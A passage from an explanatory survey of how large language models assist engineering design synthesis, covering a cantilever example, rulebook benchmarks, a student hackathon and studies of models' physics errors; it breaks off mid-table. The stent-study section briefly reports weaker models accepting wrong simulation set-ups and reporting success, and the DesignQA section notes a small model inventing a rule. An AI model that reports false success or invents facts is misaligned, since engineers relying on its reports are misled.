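# Large language models as synthesis assistants in engineering design, and their limits in the exact sciences

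## What design synthesis is and how a language model takes part in it

Engineering synthesis means finding a design that meets a set of requirements, such as a bracket that will carry a certain load or a robot that will reach a certain speed on a certain battery. Analysis means calculating how a proposed design will behave. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Since about 2023, researchers have tried them at most stages of synthesis, from reading the customer's requirements to revising a part after a simulation.

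In *Design Analysis and Synthesis*, an editorial for the *Journal of Mechanical Design*, Papalambros (2008) pointed out that analysis presumes a design, which someone must have created through synthesis. He counted as synthesis both invention and systematic ways of generating, modifying and choosing among alternatives, which often involve analysis. The two tasks differ in how many answers they allow. Two competent engineers who calculate how much a given steel bar bends under a given load should get the same number. If they are asked to design something to hold up that load, one may draw a solid bar and the other a tube, and both may be right.

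### From brief to tested design

Design work starts from a brief that states what the design must do, its limits and its operating conditions. In their textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning divide the work that follows into three phases. In conceptual design, engineers compare rough ideas using simple models and a good deal of intuition. In preliminary design, they refine the chosen concept with better models, and in detailed design they settle everything a factory needs to make the product. Engineers constantly return to earlier steps, sometimes to the very beginning.

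A German guideline for mechatronic products draws the same path as a V. *The impact of AI on engineering design procedures for dynamical systems* (de Payrebrune, Flaßkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Engineers go down the left side by splitting the task into sub-functions and picking a solution for each. At the bottom, specialists work out the mechanics, electronics and software in parallel. On the right side, engineers join the pieces and test them. Verification compares the product with its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job people wanted it for. The choices multiply on the left side, where five candidate solutions for each of six sub-functions already make 15,625 possible systems. De Payrebrune and colleagues wrote that engineers had hardly any tools for finding the best combination.

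### A worked example

A design brief might call for a steel bar 1 m long, fixed to a wall at one end and carrying 500 N at the other, roughly the weight of a 51 kg person. Engineers call such a bar a cantilever. The stress in the steel must not exceed 100 MPa, the tip must not sink more than 2 mm, and the bar must weigh no more than 8 kg. Each of these conditions is a constraint. The designer can choose the width b and depth h of the bar's rectangular cross-section.

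Most of the analysis uses two standard formulas. If F is the load, L the length and E the stiffness of the steel (200 GPa), the highest bending stress is 6FL/(bh²) and the tip sinks by 4FL³/(Ebh³). The mass follows from the density of steel, about 7,850 kg per cubic metre.

| Section (b × h) | Stress (limit 100 MPa) | Deflection (limit 2 mm) | Mass (limit 8 kg) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 40 mm | 94 MPa | 7.8 mm | 6.3 kg | Bends too far |
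| 20 × 65 mm | 36 MPa | 1.8 mm | 10.2 kg | Too heavy |
| 10 × 82 mm | 45 MPa | 1.8 mm | 6.4 kg | Passes all three |

A designer who keeps the width at 20 mm and adjusts only the depth cannot meet both limits, because the deflection limit requires a depth of at least 63 mm and the mass limit allows at most 51 mm. These constraints are coupled, meaning they share variables, so a change that satisfies one can break another. The designer has to change both dimensions together. Deflection falls with the cube of the depth, while mass rises only in proportion to it, so a deeper, narrower bar can be stiffer without being heavier. Together, the two limits require the bar to be at least 70 mm deep and no more than about 14.5 mm wide. The 10 × 82 mm bar is within these bounds, and it is a feasible design because it satisfies every stated constraint at the same time.

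So far, any feasible bar will do. Ranking them requires an objective, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. MIT's *Introduction to Design Optimization* gives the usual notation: minimise J(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where x is the list of design variables (here b and h), J is the objective, and each g is an inequality constraint. If the objective is mass, there is no lightest bar within the three limits, because the formulas allow the section to keep getting deeper, thinner and lighter. For instance, a section of 3 × 119 mm passes every check at 71 MPa, 1.98 mm and 2.8 kg.

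It would also collapse. A thin, deep bar under load can suddenly twist and swing out sideways, which engineers call lateral-torsional buckling. For a load at the tip, Virgin and Harvey, in *A lateral-torsional buckling demonstration model using 3D printing*, give the critical load as

F_cr = 4.013 √(E·I_y·G·J) / L²

where E·I_y measures the bar's resistance to bending sideways and G·J its resistance to twisting (this J is a property of the cross-section, unrelated to the objective above). In a thin rectangle both grow with the cube of the width, so thinning the bar is expensive. With a typical shear stiffness for steel, G = 77 GPa, the 10 × 82 mm bar buckles at about 6,800 N and the 3 × 119 mm bar at about 270 N, little more than half the load it has to carry. The formula is a rough guide. Virgin and Harvey printed a plastic bar 1 mm wide and 20 mm deep for which it predicts 0.42 N, and their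 measurements put the buckling load at 0.49 N.

Martins and Ning warn that an optimiser tends to exploit any weakness in the formulation, which can produce a correct solution to the wrong problem. Once the designer adds buckling as a fourth constraint, a lightest bar does exist, at about 3.8 × 110 mm and 3.3 kg. It lies where the deflection and buckling limits meet, and according to the MIT course, optimal designs often lie at such intersections. This bar has no margin against either limit, so a sensible engineer would add a safety factor.

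The brief also has less dramatic omissions. The bar's own weight adds nearly 0.1 mm to the deflection of the 10 × 82 mm section. The formulas assume a perfectly rigid wall, but a mounting that tilts by about a hundredth of a degree would use up the entire original deflection margin. If the load is applied and removed thousands of times, the steel may crack from fatigue at a stress well below the one that would break it in a single loading. Vibration, corrosion, an off-centre load and the stress around the bolts or weld at the wall also need checking. In V-model terms, the 3 mm bar passes verification but fails validation.

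Customers often want two things at once, such as a bar that is both light and stiff. Suppose the workshop stocks no steel thinner than 10 mm. A 10 × 82 mm bar weighs 6.4 kg and sinks 1.8 mm, while a 10 × 90 mm bar weighs 7.1 kg and sinks 1.4 mm. Neither is better on both counts. A 12 × 78 mm bar is feasible, but it is heavier than the 10 × 90 mm bar and bends further, so nobody should pick it. The Pareto front is the set of feasible designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Here it consists of the 10 mm bars between about 80 and 101 mm deep. The choice among them depends on what the customer values, which cannot be calculated from the formulas.

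### Verifiers, solvers and the exact sciences

A verifier is a program, calculation or test outside the language model that determines whether an answer is acceptable. For the cantilever, a few lines of code containing the formulas and the limits would be enough. Harder problems may need a full simulation, as in the EngDesign benchmark that *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced for complete design tasks. A solver searches for values of b and h that satisfy the constraints, and some solvers can also prove that no better values exist. Both depend on the engineer supplying the right constraints. Without the buckling formula, a verifier accepts the 3 mm bar and a solver may well propose it.

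That dependence separates engineering synthesis from the exact sciences, meaning here the fields (mainly mathematics, physics and chemistry) in which a proof, calculation or measurement settles whether a result is right. A mathematical proof either holds or fails, and a computer program can now check it line by line. Synthesis uses formulas from these sciences, and each calculation must meet their standards, so a deflection of 7.8 mm for a 20 × 40 mm bar is either right or wrong. Whether somebody should have considered buckling is a different kind of question, which no calculation on the original brief would have raised.

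### How a language model writes a design

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats. This procedure can lead to a physical object because engineers already describe objects in text-like form. A computer-aided design (CAD) system can store a shape as a short program of operations, such as drawing an outline and extruding it into a solid. Manufacturing instructions are programs too. A few parameters can describe a whole family of designs, such as the height, width, depth and number of shelves of a bookshelf. *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?*, a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Makatura, Foshey and colleagues, builds on such descriptions. On this view, each stage of design is a translation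 from one formal language into another, which is a task language models do well.

A fluent answer can still be wrong, because "20 × 65 mm" reads as well as "10 × 82 mm". Generating the answer involves no separate step that computes a deflection. The model may have learned enough from similar problems to get close to the right size, or it may write out the calculation or pass it to another program.

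Reasoning models take the second course. Their developers train them to write long intermediate work before they answer, so such a model can put 20 × 40 mm into the deflection formula, get 7.8 mm and try another section before the user sees anything. An agent, which takes the third course, is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as code, design software or simulators and receives their results as text. An ordinary program then does the arithmetic, which removes one source of error but not others. If the model gives the tool the wrong formula, the tool will still evaluate it precisely.

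*Opportunities for Large Language Models and Discourse in Engineering Design* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a language model could call on engineering tools during an argument about a design, before most systems that do this had been built. The paper proposed that the core of design is a goal-oriented discourse, an argument that engineers conduct with each other and in their own heads. Engineers call for simulations and experiments during the argument, and the results feed back into it. Everyone involved in designing a bicycle, for example, already knows what one looks like and that the layout has worked for over a century. That background knowledge narrows the search before any optimiser runs, and design software had never captured it.

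Göpfert and colleagues reasoned that a language model could take part in the argument, since it takes place largely in ordinary language. They described a hypothetical session in which a model helps a team improve a racing bicycle. The model prompts the team to confirm that low drag is the top priority, looks up the racing rules, searches patents, and starts an optimisation of the thin tubes that run down to the rear wheel. They doubted, however, that a model could learn spatial imagination or a causal understanding of physical processes from text alone.

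### Three roles

Language models now take part in design synthesis in three roles. The roles differ in who decides the final numbers, and therefore in what can catch a mistake before it reaches the finished part.

As an adviser, the model suggests and comments while a person decides. For the cantilever, it might propose a deeper, thinner section or a hollow tube, or mention buckling. *A Framework for LLM-powered Design Assistants* (2025) lists exploring ideas, talking with designers and evaluating designs as the main uses. In *Generative large language models in engineering design*, Chiarello, Barandoni and colleagues (2024) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 15,355 design research papers for tasks that a language model might take on. Evaluation tasks, such as assessing or solving, appeared in about 43% of the papers, and generation tasks in about 18%. The count measures what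 design researchers write about, not how well models do these tasks. Chiarello and colleagues worried about evaluation in particular, because the models' well-formatted, persuasive answers could mislead less experienced designers.

A model can also write the problem down for a solver and leave the choice of design to the solver. For the cantilever it would supply the inequalities and never name a width or a depth. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, built a system of this kind for choosing robot parts from catalogues and tried it on a small quadcopter and a wheeled robot that follows a line. The language model writes constraints such as

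target speed ≤ motor revolutions per second × wheel diameter × π

and a human designer reads them, corrects them and adds what is missing. A solver then searches the catalogues and returns a Pareto front. Every design on it is certain to be feasible, but only with respect to the constraints as written. Wilhelm and colleagues argue that better reasoning cannot close this gap by itself, since a short description of a robot leaves open which physical effects matter, and quantities such as friction may have to come from measurements on the actual machine. The advantage of the arrangement is that a wrong assumption sits in a line of the model where an engineer can find it. A bare list of parts would hide it.

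In the third role, the model is an autonomous designer that picks the values, sees how the design performs and revises it without human intervention. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this role to design a magnesium stent, a tiny mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel. The agent writes short files that set dimensions of the stent, and a separate program builds each version in CAD, simulates its expansion and scores it against the objective and the limits. The agent then receives the strains in each bend of the mesh, labelled with the same names it uses in its design files, and can analyse the full results with its own code. The agent never operates the simulator, and a person still writes the simulation set-up because, as Starostina and colleagues report, weaker models accept wrong set-ups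 and report success.

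## Reading the brief and proposing concepts

The cantilever brief was two sentences long, but many engineers work from documents of a hundred pages or more. Their first job is to find every rule that applies to the part they are designing. If they miss a rule, it never becomes a constraint that a verifier can check. They also have to notice what the brief leaves out, think of several concepts, and pick one to develop.

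### Finding the rules that apply

Formula SAE is a competition in which student teams design, build and race a car under a 140-page rulebook. *DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) combines the rulebook with CAD models and test data from the MIT team's car to create 1,451 questions for language models that accept images. Some are simple look-ups, such as quoting a numbered rule word for word. Others show an engineering drawing and ask whether the design complies with a given rule.

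For the yes-or-no tasks, the score is the share of correct answers. The rest use a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's answer that is correct, and R is the share of the correct answer that the model found. Suppose ten rules concern the suspension and a model lists eight rules, six of them relevant. Then P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67.

| Task | Questions | Random answers | GPT-4o with the whole rulebook (2024) | Best version of MCERF with GPT-5-mini (2026) |
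|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a numbered rule | 1,192 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| List all rules on a topic | 30 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Name a highlighted part | 31 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Say whether a part is visible | 62 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Check a dimension against a rule | 120 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Check performance data against a rule | 16 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o was the strongest of the five models that Doris and colleagues tried, but it often made basic mistakes. When asked for all the rules on aerodynamics, it left out three that contain the word "aerodynamic". When shown separate pictures of the steering wheel, column and rack, it called two of them the impact attenuator (a crash absorber) and the third the front hoop. On drawings, it sometimes gave a single dimension when the answer was the sum or difference of two. Its only error on performance data came from a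 chart of driver sizes, where it correctly found the heights acceptable but did not check the weights, which broke the rule.

The dimension scores are less impressive than they look. For each of 20 rules, Doris and colleagues made two drawings that comply and one that does not, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 0.67. GPT-4o scored 0.68 when it received only excerpts from the rulebook.

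Those excerpts came from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks out passages resembling the question and passes only these to the model. This can be far cheaper than supplying the whole rulebook every time, but the search in DesignQA worked on plain text and often missed the relevant rule. *MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a search that treats each page as a picture, which preserves the layout and the rule numbers. With the same model, GPT-5-mini, the score for quoting rules rose from 0.14 to 0.93. Most of the failures on this task had therefore been search failures, which a better language model alone would not have fixed.

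Overall progress was smaller. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report an average of 0.79 over the six tasks, but they count only the best-scoring version of their system on each task. The basic version averages about 0.75 across all six, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o with the whole rulebook. GPT-5-mini is a small model, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

The weakest result, 0.56 for listing all the rules on a topic, matters most for synthesis because this step produces the list of constraints. The score is low partly because the answer key includes rules that other relevant rules refer to but the question doesn't mention. An engineer would still be expected to follow such references, and a reader can't tell from the list alone that rules are missing.

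### Noticing what is missing

When the search in DesignQA did not return the requested rule, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Opus often replied that the text was not there. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, made up a rule instead. This gap is easy to spot because the question names the missing item. It was harder to spot that the cantilever brief never mentioned buckling.

DesignQA does not test whether models notice such gaps. For drawings with marked dimensions, the instructions were to assume that any dimension not shown complies with the rules. This makes the questions fair to mark, but also removes an engineer's usual reason to go back and ask. In the design benchmark VEHBench, models started designing from incomplete briefs, which is some evidence that they do not ask unprompted.

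### Proposing concepts

Once the requirements are clear, designers look for different ways of meeting them. *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models*, a 2023 study, compared model-written solutions to 12 design problems with crowdsourced solutions. Experts rated the model's ideas as more feasible and more useful on average, and the crowd's ideas as more novel. Adding a few example solutions to the prompt made the model's output more like the crowd's.

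A customer who needs a wall bracket usually wants a feasible, familiar idea. Such an idea is less useful to a team that has already thought of the familiar ones. Ratings of written concepts also don't establish whether anyone could build the designs, which a contest in Norway tested.

### The Norwegian hackathon

In October 2023, six teams at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology had 48 hours to build a free-standing device that would fire a foam Nerf dart as far as possible. *Benchmarking AI design skills* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2024) gives the full brief. The brief banned outside sources of power and compressed air, and allowed each team 300 kroner (about $30) plus anything they could scavenge from the workshop. Teams could test as often as they liked but had only one official shot.

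Five of the six teams were pairs of final-year master's students in mechanical engineering. The sixth was a pair of new PhD students who took every design decision from ChatGPT. They told it that they would be its "arms and feet", built what it described, reported the results and tried not to contribute ideas. The other teams did not know about this arrangement. The pair used GPT-4, except for a few messages they sent to the older GPT-3.5 when they reached their usage limit.

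| Team | Final design | Distance | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | Air pumped into a plastic bottle, with a long barrel | 37.66 m | 13 or 16 |
| ChatGPT | Spring in an aluminium tube | 14.80 m | 15 |
| Team 2 | Spring in an aluminium tube | 8.07 m | 13 |
| Team 1 | Compressed air in an old fire extinguisher | 6.56 m | 9 |
| Team 4 | Elastic bands launching a paper aeroplane | 5.06 m | 14 |
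| Team 5 | Slingshot made of balloons | 0.06 m | 22 |

The winners built 13 prototypes according to the conference paper and 16 according to *ChatGPT as an inventor* (2024), a longer account of the same contest, also by Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues. ChatGPT's team built 15, so on either count it worked at much the same pace as the students. Eight of its prototypes refined an existing design and seven explored a new one.

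ChatGPT first asked what materials were available, then listed five concepts and recommended a launcher powered by compressed air. The builders reported that their bicycle pump was broken and no coupling fitted the valve, so ChatGPT switched to a spring. They had a prototype they could test after 18 exchanges, and the first successful shot went 5 m. When the builders described the spring bending outwards under compression, ChatGPT correctly identified buckling and told them to put a tube around it. An electromagnetic release proved too weak, so ChatGPT replaced it with a small geared motor that wound in a fishing line to pull out a pin. Further adjustments increased the range to roughly 15 m, where it stopped improving.

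Ege and colleagues criticise several of these decisions. ChatGPT gave up on compressed air, which the winning design used, after one setback, although the workshop had 3D printers and other machines that might have made a coupling. The motorised trigger was needlessly complicated, since somebody could have pulled the pin by hand. Team 2 may have copied the idea for its own motorised trigger of the same kind, as the teams shared a room. At one point ChatGPT also proposed a motor to compress the spring. The builders told the organisers that they were embarrassed by some of what they were making and frustrated that they could not tell the other teams the ideas were ChatGPT's.

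The third fault was design fixation, the tendency to stick with an early idea or a familiar example when better options exist. Human designers have it too, especially novices. After the spring launcher stopped improving, ChatGPT recommended more testing, more tuning and better aerodynamics for the dart, which the rules forbade altering. It moved to another concept only after the organisers had the builders ask for one. By then little time remained, and the new elastic launcher shot crookedly and no further than about 10 m, so the team went back to the spring.

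Fixation also affected smaller choices. ChatGPT kept to the first list of materials even though the builders had said it was incomplete, and it never asked what machines they had. In trials before the contest, the organisers found that if they listed the workshop's machines, the model tended to base everything on the last one listed, so they described the workshop only as a well-equipped makerspace.

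ChatGPT left one concept too early and another too late, perhaps for the same reason. In both cases it responded to the latest report from the workshop, switching concepts after a failure and continuing after a success. A designer who compared the concepts would have asked how far each might shoot once it worked.

Communication was also slow. Of the 97 prompts in the chat log, Ege and colleagues classed 20 as questions and clarifications. ChatGPT's instructions were often vague, and one referred to pulleys it had never mentioned. It also failed to keep track of the team's size, suggesting that the only two members brainstorm with the others.

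Ege and colleagues drew six recommendations from all this:

1. Use the model to generate a wide range of ideas.
2. Have people make the important decisions, particularly about which ideas to drop.
3. Feed results back to the model continually, so that errors and needless complexity do not build up.
4. Use templates and structured prompts.
5. Ask explicitly for alternatives.
6. Give the model specific tasks on one subsystem at a time.

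This advice is a sensible response to the faults, but the contest did not test any of it. A second team following it would have shown whether it helps.

The contest shows that a 2023 model could take a simple brief to a working device, with people doing the building and much of the interpreting. The spring launcher was reliable, unlike several of its rivals. Its second place is much weaker evidence on whether GPT-4 was a better designer than the students, because there was only one task and each team had one official shot. Two competitive student prototypes failed in the official test. One of them had consistently shot more than 30 m in practice, and if it had worked, ChatGPT would probably have come third. Cold weather also stiffened the rubber parts in two of the students' designs. ChatGPT's builders had an extra year of education, and nobody knows how far they would have shot without it.

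### Choosing a material

Choosing among options was a weak point in the hackathon, and is easier to study on a smaller question. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, by Grandi, Patawari Jain and colleagues at Autodesk, a design software company, and Carnegie Mellon University, compares models with experts at choosing materials. The researchers combined four products (a kitchen utensil grip, a safety helmet, a spacecraft component and an underwater component) with four requirements (lightweight, heat resistant, corrosion resistant and high strength). For each of the 16 combinations, experts rated nine materials from 0 to 10. The survey collected 10,544 ratings from 136 people, or about 73 for each material in each combination.

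Three models from 2023 and early 2024 answered the same questions. They were GPT-4, the open model Mixtral, and MechGPT, which had extra training on the mechanics of materials. In the simplest set-up, their ratings differed from the individual expert ratings by an average of 2.9 to 3.2 points on a ten-point scale. The gap is large partly because the experts disagreed widely with each other. Even a model that matched the experts' average exactly would differ noticeably from most of their individual ratings.

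The largest disagreements also raise doubts about treating the experts' ratings as correct. GPT-4 rated a rubbery elastomer about 6 points higher than the experts did for a lightweight utensil grip, and plenty of real kitchen tools have soft rubber grips. It rated thermoplastic 5 points higher for a corrosion-resistant underwater part, and steel almost 5 points lower for a lightweight helmet. Both ratings seem easier to defend than the experts'. The survey questions were one line long, so people may have been imagining different products.

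A second finding holds even if the experts were wrong. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 in nearly every scenario, and MechGPT usually gave it an 8, but titanium cannot be equally suitable for a spacecraft part and a spatula handle. The models seemed to rate the material's general reputation and give too little weight to the job. Overall, Grandi and colleagues found that the models' ratings varied less than the experts' and tended to be too high.

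Changing the prompt made little difference. When GPT-4 rated all nine materials in one answer, its average error went from 2.95 to 2.91 and the run took 35 seconds instead of three minutes. When it wrote out its reasoning about each material first, the error rose to 3.48 and the run took 57 minutes. Today's reasoning models have had far more training in this kind of reasoning, so the last result may well not hold for them.

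*Using ChatGPT to refine draft conceptual schemata in supply-driven design* (2025), a paper on database design, describes an earlier experiment on specifications for smart devices that reached a similar judgement about choice. The experimenters found language models very useful for later work such as diagrams and code, but thought they still lacked the central skill of conceptual design, which is choosing the best option and defending it.

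### Engineers working with a model

Most designers who use a model will keep the decisions for themselves, as the second recommendation from the hackathon advises. There is little evidence that this improves their designs. *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025) describes an experiment with 20 novice designers, who worked with or without models that generate text and images. Experts rated the work done with AI more highly. AI helped mainly with defining the problem and generating concepts, while the participants did most of the evaluating and selecting themselves. Using text and image models together had no benefit over using just one kind.

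*Using ChatGPT to refine draft conceptual schemata in supply-driven design* describes another experiment, in which adding a language model to conceptual design led by people greatly reduced the time they needed, because they went through fewer steps, but did not dramatically change the outcome. The two results are compatible if novices benefit more, since a model's feasible, conventional suggestions are most useful to people who would not have thought of them. A sample of twenty people is too small to show whether novices do benefit more.

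The way a model presents its ideas may also matter. *ConceptVis* let users explore a model's suggestions as an interactive map of linked concepts and encouraged them to follow established design methods. It improved their performance in early idea generation. This offers some support for structured prompts, though it concerns the number and quality of early ideas, not the finished product.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that measured the time saved by tools that turn a written prompt into a design. It leaves ratings by independent experts to future work, and the qualities it suggests they judge, such as accessibility and fit with a brand, suit a screen layout better than a machine part. It also leaves open whether later reviews and corrections use up the time saved on the first draft. They easily could in hardware, because a concept that ignores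 a rule on page 90 of the brief may not fail until somebody has built it.

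## Mistakes in choosing principles, formulas and assumptions

After choosing a concept and a material, an engineer has to decide which physics applies. For the cantilever, that meant bending, deflection and, once the bar became thin, buckling. A theoretical mistake is choosing a wrong principle, formula or modelling assumption, even if the arithmetic that follows is correct. An arithmetic slip is a wrong step in the calculation, such as working out 50² as 250. Repeating the calculation on a computer removes the slip but not the theoretical mistake, which will give the same wrong answer every time.

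### Four ways to misjudge a column

A steel column under compression can fail in two main ways. A short, thick one yields, meaning that the steel squashes permanently, once the stress reaches about 250 MPa for a common structural grade. A long, thin one buckles, or bows out sideways, at a lower stress. For a column hinged at both ends, Euler's formula gives the buckling stress as

σ = π²E / (L/r)²

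where E is the stiffness of the steel (200 GPa), L is the length, and r is the radius of gyration, which measures how widely the material spreads around the column's centre line. Engineers call the ratio L/r the slenderness.

A square steel bar 20 mm wide and 289 mm long has a slenderness of 50. Euler's formula gives a buckling stress of 790 MPa, or a load of 316 kN. The arithmetic is right, but the result is irrelevant because the steel yields at 250 MPa, under a load of 100 kN. The formula applies only while the steel stays elastic. Here that requires a slenderness above about 89, where the buckling stress drops below the yield stress, so this bar would have to be at least 513 mm long. Even then, a real column near this limit fails at a lower load than either calculation predicts, because it is never perfectly straight.

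Using a formula outside its range is one of four kinds of theoretical mistake. The table shows all four on the same 20 mm bar.

| Kind of mistake | What the designer does | Calculated strength | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong governing principle | Checks an 866 mm bar for yielding, although it will buckle first | 250 MPa | 88 MPa |
| Formula outside its range | Applies Euler's formula to the 289 mm bar | 790 MPa | 250 MPa |
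| Missing physical effect | Ignores the bending in the 289 mm bar from a load that sits 5 mm off centre | 250 MPa | 91 MPa |
| Unjustified assumption about absent data | Assumes hinged ends for the 289 mm bar, but the base is fixed and the top is free | 250 MPa | 197 MPa |

The brief in the last row did not specify how the bar's ends were supported. A bar with a fixed base and a free top buckles like a hinged bar twice as long, so its effective slenderness is 100 and it buckles before it yields.

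The categories sometimes overlap. Leaving buckling out of the cantilever calculation, for example, could count as a missing effect or as the wrong governing principle. Separating them is still useful because they need different remedies. A designer can catch a formula used outside its range by checking the conditions attached to it. The same check catches a robot sized on a motor's peak power, which the motor can hold only briefly. An unjustified assumption is harder to catch by calculation because the missing fact is not in the brief. Someone has to ask the customer, look it up or measure it.

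A verifier that checks designs only against Euler's formula would accept a 300 kN load on the 289 mm bar, just as a verifier without the buckling formula accepted the 3 mm cantilever.

### GPT-4 and everyday physics

Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort a language model's mistakes in this way in *Examining the potential and pitfalls of ChatGPT in science and engineering problem-solving*. Between May and August 2023, they gave 40 homework problems from a university physics course to GPT-4. All had real-world settings, such as choosing fishing line strong enough to hang sculptures in an atrium. The well-specified problems supplied all the necessary data, while the underspecified ones left the solver to find or estimate some of it.

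GPT-4 solved 62.5% of the well-specified problems and 8.3% of the underspecified ones. The published percentages and error counts together give this breakdown:

| Outcome | Well specified | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 10 | 2 |
| Calculation error | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong physical model or bad assumption | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 16 | 24 |

Most of GPT-4's failures were slips in arithmetic or trigonometry when it had all the data, but nearly all were theoretical when some data was missing. Wang and colleagues attributed 14 of the 22 theoretical failures to a wrong model of the physical situation and 8 to a bad assumption about missing data.

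The model rarely had trouble naming the relevant physics. It usually began by listing the right concepts, which students often find hard, and went wrong when it applied them. One problem asked how much force each of 950 piles must supply to stop San Francisco's Millennium Tower from sinking. Each pile has to carry its share of the building and of the concrete slab beneath it, plus its own weight:

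F = (W_building + W_slab)/950 + W_pile

In one problem, GPT-4 left out the slab and the piles. In another, a child pulls on the drawers of a dresser, and a wall mount must keep it from tipping over. The solution requires balancing the turning effects about the point where the dresser would turn, which GPT-4 repeatedly failed to identify. It also treated a marble rolling up a ramp as a sliding block, which ignores the energy of the marble's spin. A solid marble that rolls without slipping climbs 40% higher than a sliding block with the same starting speed.

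GPT-4 was good at filling in standard facts, such as the density of seawater or the height of a famous skyscraper, but worse at estimating quantities that require a feel for ordinary objects. It assumed that a floating duck had a density of 950 kg/m³, which would put about 93% of the bird under water. The problem gave the information GPT-4 needed by stating that only 20% was submerged. Wang and colleagues give the correct density as about 260 kg/m³, although 20% in seawater works out nearer 205. GPT-4's value was more than three times either figure.

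In another problem, GPT-4 had to work out how gently a driver must brake to keep a coffee cup on the roof of a car travelling at 10 mph. It assumed a friction coefficient of 1, although 0.4 to 0.6 is typical for such materials. With a coefficient of 1, the car could stop in about 0.46 seconds without the cup sliding, but the typical values require 0.76 to 1.1 seconds. GPT-4 warned that the real time could be much longer with less friction. The warning is useful to someone who reads the whole answer, but a program that copies only the number would lose it.

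Wang and colleagues then reran the 40 problems with an instruction to solve them step by step. GPT-4 solved three problems it had failed before, including the marble and the coffee cup, but made a trigonometry error in one it had solved. The net gain of two was too small to distinguish from chance. For the coffee cup, the model this time pointed out that the coefficient was missing and, when told to make a reasonable assumption, chose 0.6. In the original run, it had pointed out missing data in only two of the underspecified problems.

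These percentages are out of date, and they come from one course, with one attempt at each problem graded against one instructor's solutions. The breakdown of the errors is more informative than the scores, because calculation errors are easy to fix.

### Beams, trusses and Python

Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) tried that remedy in *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*. Statics is the study of forces on structures that do not move, and first-year engineers learn it to calculate the loads on beams and frames. The study used GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

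Hope and colleagues first tested GPT-4o on force equals mass times acceleration. It correctly asked for the acceleration when the question omitted it, but over 100 calculations its answers were off by an average of about 14%. It tended to break multiplications into needless steps, such as splitting 9.81 into 9 and 0.81. When told to use Python, it got every answer right. The researchers kept that instruction for the rest of the study, so the later errors were mostly in mechanics rather than arithmetic.

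One problem had a 6 m beam resting on support A, 2 m from its left end, and support B, at its right end. A load of 40 kN was spread over the part to the left of A. The load presses the left end down and would lift the right end off B, so B has to hold the beam down with 10 kN while A pushes up with 50 kN.

| Answer | Support A | Support B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 kN up | 30 kN up |
| o1-preview | 30 kN up | 10 kN up |
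| Correct | 50 kN up | 10 kN down |

Both models' forces add up to 40 kN, so checking the balance of vertical forces would not reveal the error, but checking the balance of moments would. An engineer who trusted either answer would make A too weak and might leave out the bolts that hold the beam down at B. GPT-4o also failed after seeing three worked examples, even though the last was the same beam with half the load and it only had to double that answer.

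For a truss, a frame of straight bars, both models found the forces at the supports but often confused tension (pulling) with compression (pushing). This matters for design because only bars in compression can buckle. In its first attempt, GPT-4o got the size of the force in one sloping bar almost exactly right, at 841 kN, but gave it as tension instead of compression. That error would lead a designer to skip the buckling check.

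A longer prompt that spelled out the sign convention and the method helped only partly. With it, o1-preview got the size of every force right, but it said that a vertical bar with a 600 kN load hanging from it was in compression, after correctly identifying tension before. Python did not prevent these mistakes. Both models had at first written programs to solve the whole truss, which ran but represented it incorrectly. Hope and colleagues then had the models set up each equation in writing and use Python only to evaluate it.

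Hope and colleagues also built a custom version of ChatGPT with their best instructions and examples. It scored 82% on a first-year exam, compared with an average of 75% for 705 students. It scored 86% on a second exam, but it had the first exam and its marking scheme to work from. The marking gave credit for correct principles and methods, and the custom version rarely produced a fully correct solution. Partial credit is sensible for students, who are learning, but designing a real beam requires every reaction to be correct.

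The score on the second exam fell to 50% when the questions were given as pictures instead of text. In its answer to one of these picture questions, the custom version found a compressive force in a rope, which is impossible because a rope goes slack when pushed.

### Questions from a factory

Exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them. *EngiBench* (2025) criticised most existing benchmarks for concentrating on mathematical problems with similarly clean, complete information. A model can do well on such problems without having to decide what information is missing.

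In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 100 questions meant to be closer to industrial work. Many concerned a real plant that applies primer and polyurethane foam to glass, or a simulated factory with conveyors and robots. Others were about product design. An answer worthy of a senior engineer scored 1, a partly correct answer at the level of a junior engineer scored 0.5, and a wrong or nonsensical answer scored 0. The researchers asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer. This is harsh, but an engineer who asks once can't tell whether the answer is one of the good ones.

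The tests covered GPT-4o and three open models that a company can run on its own computers, so that confidential plant data can stay within the company. The DeepSeek-R1 in the table is a smaller version of the full reasoning model.

| Task | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
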